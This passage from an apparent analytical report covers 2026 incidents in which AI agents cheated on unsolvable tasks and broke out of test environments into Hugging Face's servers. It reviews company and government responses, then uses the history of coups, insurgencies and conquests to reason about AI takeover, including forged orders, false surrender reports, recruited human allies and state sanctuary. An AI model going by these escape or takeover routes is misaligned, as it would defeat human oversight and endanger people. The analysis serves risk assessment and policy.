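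The changes to training matter more in the long run. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack, and that the training then reinforced it. The company now wants to reward models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely. It is also building exercises to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions, even when they find a stolen password or another agent urges them to go further.

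These changes target the cause, but they could instead teach the models to hide their cheating, as punishment did with Cotra's imaginary AI, Alex. The company has also kept advancing. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, but by the end of October the company was describing its safeguards for outside use of Astra.

Anthropic decided in November to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it, so the decision is not evidence that companies learn from incidents.

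### What governments have done

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill would make an AI easier to stop but do little to make it less likely to misbehave.

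The bill might not even have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test. The article also notes that the bill covers systems companies offer to others, whereas OpenAI had not released the main model involved. A lawyer could reply that the agents were no longer inside any test once they reached Hugging Face's servers. But Congress could settle this by rewording the bill.

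The bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. This timing supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a warning mainly helps people who already have a plan. The bill also shows a drawback of such plans, because it was written for a different kind of incident.

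Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters would have to introduce it again, and its prospects are unclear. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that President Trump had threatened to veto Democratic legislation if his party lost its majority. AI safety does have some support in both parties.

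Another Senate proposal, a draft bill described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models. That could address the cause by giving companies a reason to fix a model before releasing it. But in September, none of three other Senate AI bills, including a ban on superintelligence, had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

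Congress is slow compared with AI progress. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the tasks AIs can complete would be more than twice as long by early December as when Lieu introduced the bill. The executive branch can act faster. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it considered their protections against cyberattacks inadequate. This was close to a product recall, but it came before the July break-in, so it wasn't a response to it. Lieu argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that only let them do nothing or shut the models down.

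Europe already has a law, the AI Act. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for advanced models on 2 August and can fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

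Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act, which exempts research, applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. A win would give companies a strong reason to make models safer before testing them. If the Commission loses, European law would have the same gap as the American bill, even though the known break-outs of 2026 all happened during testing or training.

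CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI in August for details of what happened, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. These demands matter because OpenAI had no legal duty to publish most of what it revealed. A company that expects disclosure to bring fines and bad publicity may say less next time, unless the law requires it to report.

International action has been weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". Such alerts could help, since Anthropic discovered its own break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed one.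 But the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Could an accident lead to a ban?

A serious enough accident might lead governments to stop the development of more powerful AI by making the danger obvious to them and to the public. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, lists a ban on AI research as one of four ways humanity might survive. The others are that technical barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, that extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, and that humans can detect and disable dangerous systems.

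A ban would have to cover every country that could build such systems, and it would have to last. Japan's return to nuclear power suggests that fear fades, and the temptation to break an AI ban would grow as computers became cheaper. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. A temporary ban could still be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to build AI safely.

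An accident could also lead to a ban on the wrong thing. After the 2026 break-outs, for example, governments might have banned risky cybersecurity tests. That would have prevented similar break-ins, but companies would have known less about what their models could do.

### Signs of real correction

New rules and monitoring systems are easy to count, but they don't show that AI is becoming less dangerous. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accepts that the company can't claim progress without measuring it.

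The most direct evidence would be that new models try to break out less often under the old conditions. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction doesn't show this, because it came from giving the models the instructions and software that customers use. A better test would be to give new models the same unsolvable tasks and reduced safeguards inside a securely isolated copy of the original system, where outside researchers could count the attempts. They would also need to check whether the models had recognised the test and whether any improvement extended to unfamiliar tasks.

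Such tests have to be large. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. To be 95% confident that this rate had fallen at all, it would need about 70,000 runs in a row without a break-in. Runs in the same incident may not be independent, and counting the three incidents instead of the six affected runs raises that number to about 140,000. Even then, the absence of break-ins might be due to better isolation rather than better behaviour, so the company should count failed attempts too.

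Faster reactions would be another good sign. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents might have attacked Hugging Face, and its new rules call for a pause within about an hour of detecting a serious problem. Unannounced drills could show whether staff stop an expensive run when they aren't sure anything is wrong.

Companies should also report problems that nobody else has noticed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. The framework is voluntary, but more companies might follow it. Better reporting would raise the number of known incidents, so the severity of the worst ones would be a better measure of progress than the total.

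Aviation is an example of sustained correction. Investigators examine every crash in great detail, and the United States now has fewer than one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours. The equivalent for AI would be independent investigators with a legal right to examine training records. They could explain why a model misbehaved and require every company to fix the same flaw. If agents in the next serious break-out again use a shared message board to cheat on an impossible test, companies will not have learned even the most specific lesson of 2026.

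## What failed coups, rebellions and insurgencies suggest

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few and too alike to show how often attempts to seize power fail. Since 1900, however, soldiers, rebels and protesters have made more than a thousand recorded attempts to overthrow governments or break away from them, usually against stronger opponents. Most of these attempts probably did not leave the attackers in lasting control, and people who expect AI power-seeking to fall short can cite this as evidence. But the failure rate depends heavily on what researchers count as an attempt and as a success.

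### How often attempts succeed

The best-known list of coups comes from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader. After checking 14 earlier lists against news reports, they counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded and just over half failed. They counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, so the figures don't show how many were still in charge a year later.

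Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Counting the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem. A company that recorded every blocked attempt to reach the internet would report a much lower success rate than one that recorded only break-ins.

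Rebels who fight the state from outside have usually done worse. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, studied 628 mass campaigns from 1900 to 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win territorial independence, and counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Among campaigns that had ended, 26% of the violent ones succeeded, compared with 51% of the nonviolent ones. Since 2010, the rates have been 8% for violent campaigns and under 34% for nonviolent ones.

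Stephan and Chenoweth found a similar gap between the two methods in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). They argued that unarmed campaigns attract more people and that violence against them often backfires on the government. When governments used violence, a campaign was more than four times as likely to succeed if large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders.

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), a study for RAND, examined 89 insurgencies using data from 2006. Governments had won 28, insurgents had won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were unresolved. Connable and Libicki write that most insurgencies fail. Their tally is almost even, but they started from a list of conflicts that had grown into civil wars, so it misses groups that the police crushed in their first weeks. They cite an estimate that every Latin American uprising on the Cuban model failed, so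 completely that even the names were lost.

| Kind of attempt | Period | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups | 1950–2010 | Seven days in power | 50% |
| Nonviolent campaigns | 1900–2019 | Goal reached within a year of the peak | 51% |
| Violent campaigns | 1900–2019 | Goal reached within a year of the peak | 26% |
| Insurgencies that had ended | Up to 2006 | Insurgents won outright | 36% |

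None of these rates would be reassuring if AIs made many attempts. At 26% each, ten independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Even at 8%, the chance is 57%. But each of these human attempts targeted a single government. An AI that captured one capital would still face all the other states, as successful rebels did.

### Why people back the side they expect to win

A few hundred soldiers can sometimes overthrow a government that commands tens of thousands. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains this by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by making the same choice as everyone else. He collected data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

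An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or die. Both sides also try to avoid a real battle, because it could ruin the country they want to rule. Each officer therefore tries to guess which side the other officers will join. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, Orbach (2017) writes that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

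An officer's beliefs about who will win a coup can matter more than her sympathies. Suppose backing the winner is worth 1 to her, backing the loser is worth 0, and backing the side she prefers adds 0.2. If she prefers the plotters and thinks they will win with probability *p*, joining them is worth *p* + 0.2 and staying loyal is worth 1 − *p*, so she joins if *p* is above 40%. An officer who prefers the government joins if *p* is above 60%. A convincing radio announcement that the coup has already succeeded could raise *p* above 60% for both officers and win them over.

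This is why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations, and why Singh advises them to announce that they have won instead of explaining their grievances. Senior generals also have the connections to make victory look certain, which helps explain why their coups succeed more often than those led by junior officers.

The same mechanism can defeat the stronger side. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, opposed them. Singh argues that the hardliners had much more force than Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced people that large numbers of soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and cancelled an attack on the Russian parliament.

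An AI that needed people to run its factories or weapons would have a similar task. It would have to convince them that it was going to win, whether or not they liked it. It might forge orders from commanders or fill the news with false reports of surrender. An AI that already handled a government's communications would be better placed to do this than one hiding on stolen processors, much as a senior general is better placed than a lieutenant to lead a coup.

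Winning over other AIs could be easier. Copies of one model might not need persuading, because each could predict what the others would do from what it would do itself. AIs from different companies would have to guess about one another, as officers do in a coup. Governments can also exploit this guesswork. If undecided humans and AIs can see data centres going offline one after another, they have a reason to abandon the rebellion.

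Orbach criticizes Singh's theory because seven of the eight case studies come from Ghana and the data start in 1950, which leaves out cases where ideology mattered. The German officers' plot to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 collapsed after the news spread that he was alive, because few soldiers would act against him. In Japan in 1936, rebels lost their remaining chance once the emperor ordered the army to put them down.

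The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people may believe a claim of victory only if they already doubt the government's right to rule. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, thinks the theory has to account for each country's history, since coups are almost routine in some places and shocking in others. No AI has ever ruled a country, so an announcement that one had taken over might seem absurd, and people would keep obeying the government.

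### What happened after attempts failed

People who fail to seize power sometimes succeed later. In November 1923 Hitler led about 2,000 supporters through Munich, hoping to start a national revolution. Police opened fire and the march collapsed. A court sentenced him to five years in prison, but he was free after about nine months. He then pursued power through elections and became chancellor in 1933.

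Fidel Castro's attack on the Moncada barracks in Cuba failed in July 1953. The government released him under an amnesty two years later, and he came back with a guerrilla force. Connable and Libicki estimate that in mid-1958 he had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers. But the United States had already stopped supporting the government, and after several well-publicised defeats the army began to desert. Castro had won by the start of 1959.

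In Venezuela, Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in February 1992. According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh argues that the plotters had widespread support but failed because of a garbled message. The government then let Chávez appear on television to tell his comrades to surrender, and the short speech made him famous. He left prison in 1994 and won the presidency in 1998.

In all three cases the state defeated the attempt but later released its leader, who still wanted power and now had more admirers. Hitler and Chávez also changed their methods, so better defences against an armed uprising would not have stopped them. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it blocked one route of escape and kept using a model that was still looking for others.

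A failed coup can also strengthen the people in power. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, rebels occupied a television station and broadcast to the nation, which should help a coup succeed under Singh's theory. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still free and addressed the public by mobile phone. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. The government then ruled under a state of emergency for two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In 2017 voters narrowly approved a large increase in the president's powers. A government that defeated an AI's attempt to take power could also use the attempt to expand its own powers.

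In 1991, Soviet plotters launched a coup to preserve the Soviet Union by stopping a treaty that would have moved power from the central government to the republics. The coup lasted three days, and Powell and Thyne count it as a failure. It discredited the central government so badly that the Soviet Union ceased to exist that December. An AI's failed attempt to take power could likewise bring down a government or a company without giving the AI any power.

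These cases are famous because their consequences were unusual, and most of the other failed coups in Powell and Thyne's data are little known. We therefore can't use the famous cases to estimate how often a failed attempt leads to something larger.

It can be hard to tell whether an insurgency is over. Connable and Libicki found that insurgencies last a median of ten years. Governments that lose tend to collapse quickly, while defeated insurgents fade slowly and may only be dormant. Peru crushed the Shining Path guerrillas in 1992, but they re-emerged about ten years later. Encouraging signs can also mislead. Reported defections from the communist side in Vietnam rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000 in the year after the Tet Offensive of 1968, yet the communists won the war in 1975. A long quiet spell after an AI incident, or a sharp fall in the number of hidden copies investigators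 find, would be similarly weak evidence of success.

### Does one coup attempt lead to another?

In 1990 John Londregan and Keith Poole described a "coup trap", in which a coup makes further coups more likely. If failed coups had the same effect, a contained AI attempt to take power might make further attempts more likely. But their research was mainly about successful seizures of power. Powell and Thyne also note that its data included seizures by groups outside the state, which they would not call coups.

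Repeated coup attempts in one country don't prove that the first caused the second. Suppose half of all countries have a 10% chance of an attempt each year, the other half have a 1% chance, and no attempt affects any later one. A country that had an attempt last year would still have a 9.2% chance of one this year, compared with 5.3% for a country that didn't, because the country that had an attempt was probably in the high-risk half all along.

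Failure could make later attempts less likely to succeed. Singh argues that after many previous coups, officers may doubt that the next plotters can succeed. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer is not convinced, because officers could blame the earlier failures on incompetent leaders and still follow a new leader they respect.

A series of AI break-outs at one company would raise the same question. The first might have left behind passwords or instructions that helped the next, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, or the company's security might have been poor throughout. Removing those passwords or instructions would help in the first case, but in the second the company would have to improve its security.

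### Small forces that conquered large societies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a 2020 essay about three men who did far better than most rebels.

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he captured the capital of the Aztec Empire, which had millions of subjects.
- Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men.
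- Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, which gave it a powerful position in the trade of the Indian Ocean. He took Malacca with roughly 1,200 men.

Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly. They had a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and often quarrelled among themselves. They made up for this with experience, cunning and an ability to exploit local divisions. He concludes that an AI might also take over without a huge initial advantage.

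One objection is that Cortés and Pizarro owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox devastated the Aztec capital before Cortés's final siege, and an epidemic may have killed the Inca emperor whose death led to a civil war just before Pizarro arrived. Afonso is Kokotajlo's best answer, because disease did not help him. But Afonso mostly captured ports and controlled sea routes, and did not conquer the interior of India, so of the three cases his looks most like local power.

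Another objection is that Cortés did not win with 500 men alone. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside him because they hated Aztec rule. This makes the conquest less surprising, but the analogy is not much more reassuring, because a misaligned AI could also recruit people who wanted help against their enemies. They might not realise until too late that the AI was more dangerous than those enemies.

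The conquerors also had a home country that their enemies could not reach, which a rogue AI might lack. Ships kept bringing men, horses and weapons from Europe. After the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, he rebuilt his army and returned. An AI whose data centres were all within reach of its opponents might not get a second chance.

Finally, Kokotajlo chose three successes, but other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led an expedition into Florida in 1528. Of the about 300 men who marched inland, four eventually reached Mexico. The essay therefore refutes the claim that a small force can never conquer a much larger society, but it doesn't show that small forces usually succeed.

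### How far AIs resemble human rebels

An AI would have several advantages over human rebels. Police can end a rebellion by arresting its leader, but shutting down one copy of an AI leaves the others running. According to RAND's summary of the insurgency study, unified organisations do better than fragmented networks. The unified ones were human groups with a clear chain of command, but copies of a model might be as unified without one. An AI may also be harder to deter. Plotters who see a coup failing usually surrender or flee in the hope of saving themselves and their soldiers, but an AI that expects its developer to delete it anyway has little to lose by continuing.

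Other differences favour humans. Guerrillas can live in the mountains on food from sympathetic villages, but a large AI needs chips and a steady supply of electricity. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents rarely survive or win without a sanctuary. Among conflicts with a clear winner, insurgents with a foreign government's support won about two for every one they lost. Where that support was completely withdrawn, they won only one for every four they lost. These correlations may not be causal, since a sponsor might abandon a cause that is already failing. But they suggest that a rogue AI would be much more dangerous if a state gave it a safe place to run, and that an agreement between states not to do so would be valuable.

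Developers can also retrain or delete an AI, whereas prison could not reliably change what Hitler or Castro wanted. Developers lose this advantage if a copy has escaped. Retraining may fail to change the AI's aims, and a later model might learn from published accounts of what went wrong.

The analogy can be reversed, with AIs in power and humans as the rebels. Chenoweth's figures would then offer humans some hope, since about half of all nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Those campaigns often won because soldiers refused to shoot, as in Serbia in 2000, or because business leaders and unions stopped cooperating with the government. Human protesters could rely on such refusals less and less as automation advanced.

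Powell and Thyne's coup data leave out 52 cases in which a country's leader illegally took more power, because the leader was already in office. An AI that first gained control of important work with its developer's approval, and only later refused to give it up, would be more like those leaders than like an officer staging a coup. The failure rate of ordinary coups is therefore weak evidence of how often that strategy works.

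### The attempts that nobody made

Historical records of coups, rebellions and insurgencies mostly cover attempts by people who thought they had a chance. Since 1950, there have been roughly 490 coup attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, or about one every 25 years per country. In the other years, potential plotters may have been loyal, or they may have judged their chances too poor to try.

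This makes the recorded success rate a poor guide to a typical would-be rebel's chances. Suppose 100 groups want to seize power, and 20 have a 50% chance of success while the other 80 have a 5% chance. If only the first 20 try, the recorded success rate would be about 50%. If all 100 tried, it would be about 14%. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge a related problem, that campaigns crushed early don't appear in their data. Both omissions make seizing power look easier than it is.

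But AIs might not be as selective about when to try. Overconfident AIs, or AIs with nothing to lose, would make many of the attempts that cautious humans avoid. In the example, the 20 cautious groups would succeed ten times on average. If all 100 groups tried, they would succeed 14 times, but the success rate would fall from 50% to 14%. They would also fail 86 times instead of ten, which would give people far more warnings if the failures came first. AIs that waited for a good opportunity would instead make few attempts and succeed at a high rate. We can't infer from a low failure rate among coups, or a high one among insurgencies, which pattern AIs would follow.
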